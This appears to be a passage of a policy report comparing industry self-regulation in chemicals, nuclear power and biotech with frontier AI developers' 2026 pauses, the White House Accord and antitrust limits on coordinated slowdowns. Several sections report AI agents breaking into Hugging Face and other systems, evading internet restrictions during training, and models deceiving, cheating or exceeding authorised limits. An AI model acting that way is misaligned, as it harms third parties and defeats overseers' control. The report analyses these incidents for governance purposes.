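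In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into guidelines for the research it funded, so laboratories that ignored them could lose their funding. Even with this penalty in place, a close race for a valuable result led to a violation the next year. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with a group at Harvard to clone the gene for rat insulin, and it used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but outsiders learned of the breach only months later.

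Companies that make DNA to order face constant commercial pressure. A customer could use their products to build a dangerous virus, so many of them compare orders with the genes of known pathogens and check who is buying. Several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA to order.

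Screening DNA orders costs money, mainly because experts have to examine the orders that software flags, most of which are harmless. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. Honest customers get the same DNA either way, so they have little reason to pay more for screening. As DNA becomes cheaper to make, screening also accounts for more of the price. Joining a voluntary screening program may impress governments, but it does little to attract buyers.

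For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested the industry by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The test shows that a determined buyer could get past the screening of the time, but not whether the common procedure had made companies more careful than they would have been without it.

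In 2024 the US government planned to require researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. That would have given suppliers a commercial reason to screen, because those that refused would have lost customers. In May 2025 a presidential order called for the rules to be revised.

### Which conditions AI developers share

| Standard | Outside checking | Penalty for breach | Shared damage from one accident | Legal threat | Result |
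|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None at first; reviews by other companies from 1996 | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | High after Bhopal, negligible after 1989 | New regulation | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Certificate renewed every three years | Loss of certificate | Probably still low | New regulation | No further effect found |
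| INPO | Inspections by INPO and other operators | Embarrassment, higher premiums, report to the regulator | Very high | Closure of the plant | Much safer plants, cause uncertain |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate | Low | Existing pollution law | Better compliance, lower emissions |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | None | Disapproval of colleagues | High | Possible legislation | No known breach in seven months |
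| Gene-synthesis screening | Occasional tests | Loss of membership | Potentially very high | Guidance and funding rules | Wide adoption, but easy to evade in 2024 |

AI developers most resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and one company's accident could damage the rest. Evaluators embedded at AI developers also have some of the access that an INPO team has. But AI developers compete for the same customers, which nuclear operators mostly did not, and no American regulator can shut down an AI lab the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant. There is also no insurer that all AI developers depend on and that charges careless ones more.

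AI developers' standards look more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Each developer sets its own limits, and no company is known to have been dropped as a signatory for missing the Seoul deadline. The chemical studies suggest that such standards will do most to prevent failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a model or an agent that damages a customer's files. They will probably do least about harm that falls mainly on other people, which worries the public most.

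In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote two of the chemical studies, says successful programmes tend to have three things in common: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. AI developers have begun to build the checks and the forum themselves. They can't create the threat of regulation, although some have asked for regulation.

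## What holding back costs, and whether rivals follow

Suppose an AI developer is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival and thirty weeks ahead of an outsider, a company that takes no part in any shared standard. The leader then postpones its next training run by six weeks. The table gives the resulting leads in weeks.

| | Leader over rival | Leader over outsider | Rival over outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
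| Nobody waits | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| Only the leader waits | 2 | 24 | 22 |
| Leader and rival both wait | 8 | 24 | 16 |

A leader that waits six weeks alone loses three quarters of its eight-week lead over the rival. If the rival waits too, the leader keeps its full lead over it, but the outsider gains six weeks on both. Shared caution therefore reduces the ground a leader loses by waiting, but only to companies that also wait.

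The rival has less reason to like the arrangement. If it keeps working while the leader waits, it ends up only two weeks behind. If it also waits, it stays eight weeks behind and loses six weeks of its lead over the outsider. If the leader agrees to wait only when the rival does, as in Han and colleagues' pledge, the rival can't gain on the leader by refusing, because the gap stays at eight weeks. Agreeing still shrinks the rival's lead over the outsider by six weeks, so the rival has to want the extra time for safety or expect a penalty for refusing.

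Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and that they lead Chinese developers by six to twelve months. If so, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and a company with a one-month lead would fall behind. The same delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese developers.

The lead over China also limits how long American developers can wait together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than that lead. The lead would cover between four and eight joint delays of six weeks each, assuming that Chinese developers kept advancing at the same speed. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, but by his own estimates, American restraint could provide one year at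 most. Any more time would have to come from China slowing down too or from a longer American lead.

Weeks are an imperfect measure because developers' weekly progress can change. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. Six weeks would then bring as much improvement as 8 to 18 weeks did a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. But a company that is behind can learn from the leader's research, as Askell and colleagues point out. If some of the outsider's progress comes from copying, a pause by the leaders slows it too, and it gains less than six weeks.

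The financial cost is harder to estimate. By the rough method that put one month's delay at $2 billion, Anthropic would have lost about $2.8 billion in third-quarter revenue if its business had been running six weeks late. But a delay at the start of training affects sales only months later, and older products keep selling in the meantime.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. WPXI reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares by the close because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global ones. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, so part of the news was five weeks old.

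### Whether rivals copy a careful leader

The case for a careful company staying in the race is that its example changes how rivals behave, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Competition for recruits is one way this happens, and he thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt published safety methods, and detailed risk reports give the public a better basis for oversight. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

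The objection, which Amodei partly accepts, is that a leader also speeds up the field. Rivals work faster to catch up, and investors give them more money to do so. The value of the leader's example therefore depends on what rivals copy. If they copy both its safeguards and its speed, the public gets better-protected models sooner, with less time to discover what the safeguards miss.

It is also hard to tell why a company adopted a practice. In thezvi's view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and events sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. The same is presumably true of its rivals. A practice may spread because companies imitate one another, face the same danger, respond to government requests or find it good for business.

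Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at least thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says the other leading companies followed Anthropic. The order of publication and the frameworks' shared if-then design are both consistent with imitation.

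Government pressure explains the timing better. OpenAI had written a statement on frontier risk for the UK's AI Safety Summit within about two months of Anthropic's policy. The Seoul commitments gave their signatories until early 2025 to publish a framework. Only three of the best-known developers had one when the companies signed in May 2024, but METR's list from around the deadline has eleven. OpenAI (2025) also prepared a progress report for the Paris summit on its voluntary commitments.

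Imitation and government pressure probably worked together. Ministers could ask sixteen companies for a framework in 2024 because a few companies had already shown what one looked like. A careful developer can therefore influence its rivals by giving governments something specific to ask for, even if the rivals would not have copied it on their own. This claim is more modest than Amodei's because the influence depends on a government being willing to ask.

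Rivals could also follow more easily because an if-then promise requires little of a developer until its model reaches a threshold. Shared danger is a weaker explanation, because Z.ai faced the same dangers and signed the same commitments but still had not published a framework as of June 2026.

Broad competitor clauses appeared in a similar order, first at Anthropic, then at Google DeepMind, then at OpenAI. Shared commercial pressure may explain this as well as imitation does, but a leading developer that relaxes a promise makes it easier for others to do the same.

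Anthropic also relaxed its 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it had a model that needed the third. According to Obsolete, the promise included detailed tests to detect when a model was approaching the fourth level. When the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy did not contain those tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original promise.

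### Holding back the strongest models

In 2026 three leading developers restricted access to their strongest models. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and in September OpenAI limited the first release of Astra to a small group. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

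OpenAI's own framework required stronger safeguards once Astra reached the Critical level, so the company would probably have restricted the model without Anthropic's example. This explains the decision better than imitation does, although the sequence again fits imitation. Restricting a model was not new to either company. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI decided in 2019 that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and Amodei led the research team that had built it.

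Shared danger therefore explains restricted releases better than it explains frameworks. Models from different companies became capable of serious cyberattacks within months of one another, and a developer whose model helped an attacker could expect lawsuits and angry customers. But restriction did not always work. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

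Commercial interest may also have played a part. A company short of computing capacity loses less by limiting access, and a model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic repeatedly issued warnings in 2026 close to product launches or fundraising, but concedes there is no proof that the timing was deliberate. Amodei's statement that the company gave up much of its lead by withholding Mythos is evidence against a commercial motive, though he is an interested party.

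A restricted release is fairly easy for a rival to copy because it doesn't have to slow research. The developer loses sales and perhaps some customers, but its staff can still use the model to build the next one. Delaying a training run is much harder for a rival to copy because it postpones the next model.

### The restraint of late 2026

Developers held back more often in the second half of 2026 than in any earlier period. The table lists the main steps, including two that were only requests or proposals.

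| Date | Step | What companies gave up | Conditional on rivals? | Response of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter from employees | Nothing | Yes, it asked for an international framework | Support from staff at several companies |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Training time | No | Anthropic paused some training after incidents of its own |
| 12 September | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | No | OpenAI made a similar promise the same day |
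| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training time; OpenAI gives no figure for the cost | No | Anthropic and Google kept releasing models |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | No | Anthropic and Google kept releasing models |
| 29 September | White House Accord | The cost of controls and an auditor | No | Six companies signed together |
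| November | Anthropic delayed its next large training run | At least six weeks | No | Apparently no matching delay by early December |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds | Secrecy about its perplexity scores | Yes, the thresholds would apply to all developers | Amodei welcomed the measure |

In every actual delay in the table, a company held itself back without waiting for its rivals. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if all its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. So far, neither the offer nor the employees' letter nor OpenAI's proposal has led to a delay.

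OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone for weeks at a time, after the employees had said that no company could. The employees may still be right about longer periods, since a company that can delay for six weeks may not be able to do so for a year.

### Pauses that followed security incidents

OpenAI paused some training soon after its own security failures. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 18 August, the company said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

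The September pause went further, covering evaluation as well as training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

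Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and in August the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses show that a developer can interrupt some of its most valuable work without any assurance about its competitors. They are not evidence that a shared standard caused anyone to hold back, because a company whose agents have just attacked somebody else's computers has good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do. It needs to find the fault, regulators may ask questions, and a second attack would be much harder to excuse.

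OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no estimate and did not say how long the pause lasted. Its rivals kept selling new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. But these dates are weak evidence about whether rivals slowed their research, because companies train models well before releasing them, and Opus 5.5 must have been nearly ready when OpenAI paused.

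Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's incident, the attack on Hugging Face, had happened to it, because similar though less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a comparable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His reasoning resembles that of the nuclear operators who called one another hostages, except that no AI company had yet suffered a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island.

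He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought developers would not have known what to do with the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to show the problems that worried him. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those problems. If he is right, a week of delay is more useful for safety than it was three years earlier. It also means giving up more progress, since progress is faster.

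### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and by the evening the heads of three rival laboratories had endorsed it. According to Berkowitz, Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour after publication, although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details needed working through.

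The endorsements were quick partly because they required little. The posts by Musk and Hassabis, as Berkowitz quotes them, did not commit their companies to anything. Altman matched the promise on embedded evaluators, the only one of Amodei's three steps that a company could take alone, and it did not require anyone to slow down. Nobody that day set the joint limits on the pace of progress that made up the second step, which needed the rest of the industry to take part and, Amodei thought, governments to help with legal obstacles.

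Still, OpenAI's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer following another. Both companies offered evaluators "employee-like access", so it is hard to doubt that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic. But the access OpenAI actually granted in November was much narrower than Anthropic's.

Political pressure probably encouraged the agreement. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were pressing the House leadership to stay in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules written by others.

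David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they refused, their statements would look like an attempt to capture regulation or influence the election. Both companies delayed important work in the following months. Neither delay fully meets his challenge, because OpenAI was responding to an incident and Anthropic waited only a few weeks, but both companies did more than he seems to have expected.

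Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker largely republishes other outlets' articles, so the count is second-hand. The last model was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google reportedly says ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

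If the count is right, Google's endorsement of pacing did not noticeably slow its releases. But Hassabis had not promised slower releases, and the company could have extended its safety work without postponing a launch. The four releases came before Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on 30 November, so they don't show how Google responded to the delay.

### What the White House Accord asks for

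The Accord of 29 September is the only step in the table that rival developers took together. Its full title is the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, and it takes up one page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four requirements, which it calls layers:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
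- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The tech leaders had suggested slowing the development of frontier AI, but none of these requirements limits its speed. A company can comply without postponing a training run or stopping at any level of capability. It might have to delay a model to fix a problem the auditor found, but the quoted text sets no deadline for the fix and does not require the company to hold back the model in the meantime. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself.

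The Accord therefore does little to change what a company loses by waiting. All six signatories must pay for the same controls and audits, so a careful signatory no longer bears that expense alone, but for companies of this size the expense is small compared with the value of six weeks. The Accord doesn't help a signatory that wants to wait six weeks, because the other five have not agreed to wait too.

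The Accord could still make later agreements easier. The signatories committed to meeting regularly and updating their safety standards as models improve, which gives them a forum they lacked before. They also said they would carry out the four requirements whether or not a law obliged them to, so no signatory can excuse a breach by pointing to a rival.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues for the Accord's light approach. Companies can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license them, and auditors may find flaws before anyone suffers harm. It also argues that a public promise might allow the FTC to punish a company that breaks it. But it says the Accord doesn't make clear when the government may intervene or with what tools.

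Some important companies did not join. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Accord is a poor example of rivals imitating a careful leader, since the president brought the companies together and signed it with them. Shared danger may also have helped, because the Accord followed reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. The companies also had a commercial reason to sign if they expected a voluntary agreement to cost them less than a law.

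### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. This delay is a better test of restraint because Amodei says that no safety incident caused it. Pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data, is the first and most expensive stage, so delaying it pushes back every later stage.

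The company seems to have used the time to work on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to areas such as safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving. Anthropic was also training its most sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal, and had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

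Moving that many engineers is a sacrifice, and it makes the delay more credible, since a company that only wanted publicity could have changed a date and left its staff where they were. But Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time. If they recovered two of the six weeks, the leader in the opening example would keep a lead of four weeks instead of two.

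Rivals also have little way of confirming the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. The mention in the prospectus is some evidence, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's embedded staff might be able to check the dates, but that would reassure a rival only if METR reported them.

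The 14-day rule sets a company's research back by much less than 14 days. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster, using the old model for 14 days leaves them behind by 2.8 days of work at the old speed, which takes about 2.3 days to make up with the new model. If the new model doubled their speed, catching up would take a week. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is accelerating its research most, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

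Even an observer inside Anthropic might struggle to judge whether the company had kept the rule. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides which projects qualify. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could improve both its safety and its commercial value.

It is too early to say whether rivals will copy either measure. Amodei announced them on 30 November, which left competitors only weeks to respond before the end of the year. The prospectus had revealed the delay in October, but in a section on business risks and without calling on others to follow. If rivals copy the delay as quickly as they copied embedded evaluators, they should announce waiting periods early in 2027. If they don't, the most likely reason is that a waiting period, unlike a promise to admit evaluators, reduces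 their lead.

Anthropic may also have been following a rival. It decided on the delay by late October, after OpenAI had paused its own training and shelved a model. Because OpenAI had also stopped for a time, Anthropic lost less ground by waiting. There is no evidence that OpenAI's pauses influenced the decision, and Amodei presents it as Anthropic's own choice. If they did, the delay would be the kind of matching that a shared standard is supposed to produce.

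### Thresholds that everyone would share

OpenAI wants all developers to wait at the same points, so that none is disadvantaged by waiting alone. In an early statement, it said that frontier developers should agree on shared safety principles. Later, it asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The proposal of 30 November sets out two principles for such standards.

The first is a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI argues that an AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is a requirement to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, beginning with the ability to monitor what models are doing.

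The company also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. The commitment requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until it concludes that control is impossible, and the company would presumably make that judgement itself.

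OpenAI did not pause again when it made the proposal, but it gave up some secrecy by publishing its perplexity scores. The proposal leaves the first limit open. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it also does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide. But he welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common way of measuring capability.

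A threshold affects a race differently from a joint delay of six weeks. Suppose the leader reaches the threshold eight weeks before its rival and needs ten weeks to prove its safeguards. If the rival also needs ten weeks once it arrives, it passes the threshold eight weeks after the leader, so the gap is unchanged. But if the rival does its safety work in advance and needs only two weeks after arriving, both companies pass in week ten and the leader loses its entire lead.

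This gives developers a good reason to work on safeguards early, because a company that is ready when it reaches the threshold does not have to wait. It also gives the leader a reason to keep its safety methods secret, because if it publishes them during its ten weeks, the rival can copy them and finish sooner. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on companies publishing such methods for others to adopt. A shared threshold could therefore discourage the behaviour he hopes rivals will imitate, unless the standard also requires developers to share what they learn.

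## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Rival developers that delay a release together or adopt a shared threshold must agree on when to hold back a product. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, because rivals that agree to supply less can usually charge more. Developers could therefore face penalties even if they keep the agreement.

### The American and European rules

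Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, regardless of the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group.

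Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that a coordinated pause could also fall under the per se rule. In form, a pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts sometimes exempt an agreement from this rule if it is of an unfamiliar type or if the product could not exist without it, as when sports teams agree on the rules of a game. AI developers can sell models without agreeing to pause, so they would have to argue that a pause is an unfamiliar type of agreement.

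Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the agreement.

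The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC enforce antitrust law, and states and customers can also sue. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The DOJ can also prosecute per se violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison for them. Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to deter developers even from agreements that a judge might eventually uphold.

EU law similarly separates agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that merely have that effect. Unlike the American per se rule, it lets companies defend even the first kind. They must show that the agreement brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. But the European Commission can also act against concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement, according to the discussion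 of pricing software in Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

In the closest European precedent, carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be agreeing to protect the public more, but the case still shows how lawful technical cooperation can lead to an illegal agreement. Roger Alford, a former senior antitrust official at the DOJ, thinks AI developers could face a comparable charge if they agreed not to introduce safety measures. A shared standard is therefore legally safer if it sets only a minimum and leaves every developer free to exceed it.

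### Which kinds of cooperation carry more risk

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the legal risks of several kinds of cooperation in the United States. The ranking in the table follows largely from his analysis.

| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing one's own safety framework | Very low | It involves no agreement with a rival |
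| Sharing safety research | Low | A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find benefits |
| Setting a common technical standard | Low to moderate | Members could use it to keep competitors out |
| Exchanging release plans | High | Each company could compete less hard without an explicit deal |
| Agreeing to pause together | Highest | A court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output |

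A scheme's details can change its place in this ranking. If one company tests another's unreleased model, for example, it may learn roughly when the model will go on sale. An outside evaluator can avoid this problem by telling the other companies only whether the model passed.

Standards carry less legal risk when anyone can help write them and compliance is voluntary. The European Commission's guidelines favour such standards when the procedure for adopting them is also transparent. American law requires courts to judge the work of standards bodies under the rule of reason.

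It matters who controls the standard because companies have used safety as a pretext for shutting out rival products. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court upheld a steel producer's liability in 1988.

Penalizing companies that don't adopt a standard adds to the legal risk. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to sue over a gas association's refusal to approve its burner, because gas companies would not supply fuel for unapproved burners. If chip makers and cloud companies jointly refused to serve AI developers that had not adopted a safety standard, they could expect a similar claim.

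The terms of the agreement also matter. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is easier to defend in court but does much less to ease the pressure to race, because a company that slows down still can't count on its rivals to do the same.

Even a company acting alone can face legal trouble if its promise amounts to an offer to a competitor. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting its only major rival to collude. On a public call with investors, Valassis had offered to end a price war if the rival cooperated. Anthropic's promises to match its competitors' caution are also public and conditional, but they concern safety instead of prices, and no regulator appears to have objected to them.

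### Four ways to organise a pause

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Work resumes only after the developers have studied the danger and met specified safety thresholds.

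Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead's 2025 paper assesses the antitrust risk of each:

- Voluntary pausing. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
- A pausing agreement. The developers sign a contract to have their models tested, report failures to one another and pause. This version is the most likely to count as an illegal restriction of output.
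- A mutual auditor. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one developer's model fails. Independent, objective tests make this version easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back another company's product.
- A legal requirement. Developers that pause because the law obliges them to do not violate antitrust law.

Separate contracts with an auditor may protect developers from antitrust liability less than they seem to. American courts found Apple liable for organising a conspiracy among publishers over e-book prices, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. The auditor would have to be independent in practice and could not carry messages between companies about how long they would like to wait.

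OpenAI once promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to general AI. That promise raises a similar problem. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the help. Once the two companies worked out the terms, their arrangement could look like an agreement to restrict output.

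In the Lawfare article, Felstead identifies a more general difficulty. A pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defection, but these steps also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

The law is therefore a bigger obstacle in a prisoner's dilemma, where developers need penalties that usually require an agreement, than in an assurance game, where each developer can reassure the others by publishing evidence of its own caution. American courts have generally not treated companies as conspiring when they merely watch and respond to one another. Six developers that each admitted evaluators, published the findings and then decided separately to wait would be in a much stronger legal position than six that signed a contract to wait.

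### Whether developers exaggerate the risk

The first legal challenge came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They say the agreement was largely formed on 12 September, when the heads of the other companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually.

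The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that there was an agreement, since the posts by Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reports that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, though that ruling does not settle whether the companies broke the law. The case does confirm Felstead's warning that private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what federal officials think of the cooperation.

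The possible damages look small compared with the cost of slowing down. Suppose 20 million people each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made six months of their subscriptions worth 5% less. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. By the earlier rough estimate, a one-month delay could cost Anthropic alone about $2 billion in revenue. In the two-company race at a 75% risk of disaster, a company would prefer to race against a cautious rival only if the expected legal cost of cooperating exceeded an eighth of the prize. Possible prosecution, or a court order to stop cooperating, is a better reason to hesitate than the damages.

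Some developers have played down the legal obstacle. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The three had also cooperated that spring to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to reports cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Antitrust law evidently did not stop them from cooperating when they shared a strong interest, though neither project required them to delay a product.

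Several antitrust experts also think existing law gives developers enough freedom to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, Clubic reports, presumably because a catastrophe would reduce output far more than a delay would. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can protect a restriction necessary to a legitimate joint project.

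Lawrence's argument is strongest for a pause that forms part of a wider safety project, such as a short halt while developers jointly investigate a dangerous capability, and weaker if delay is the agreement's only purpose. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence.

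Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that it would protect a cartel. Sacks called the request a pretext for forming one, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried in part that the combination would protect established companies from new competitors.

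A company that sincerely believes AI is dangerous can still profit from an agreement to slow down. If its rivals also wait, it can postpone expensive training and keep selling its current models with less risk that a rival will release a better one. An exemption from competition law that covered any agreement made in the name of safety would allow this, so the limits of the exemption matter more than the companies' motives.

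### Guidance, advance review and exemptions

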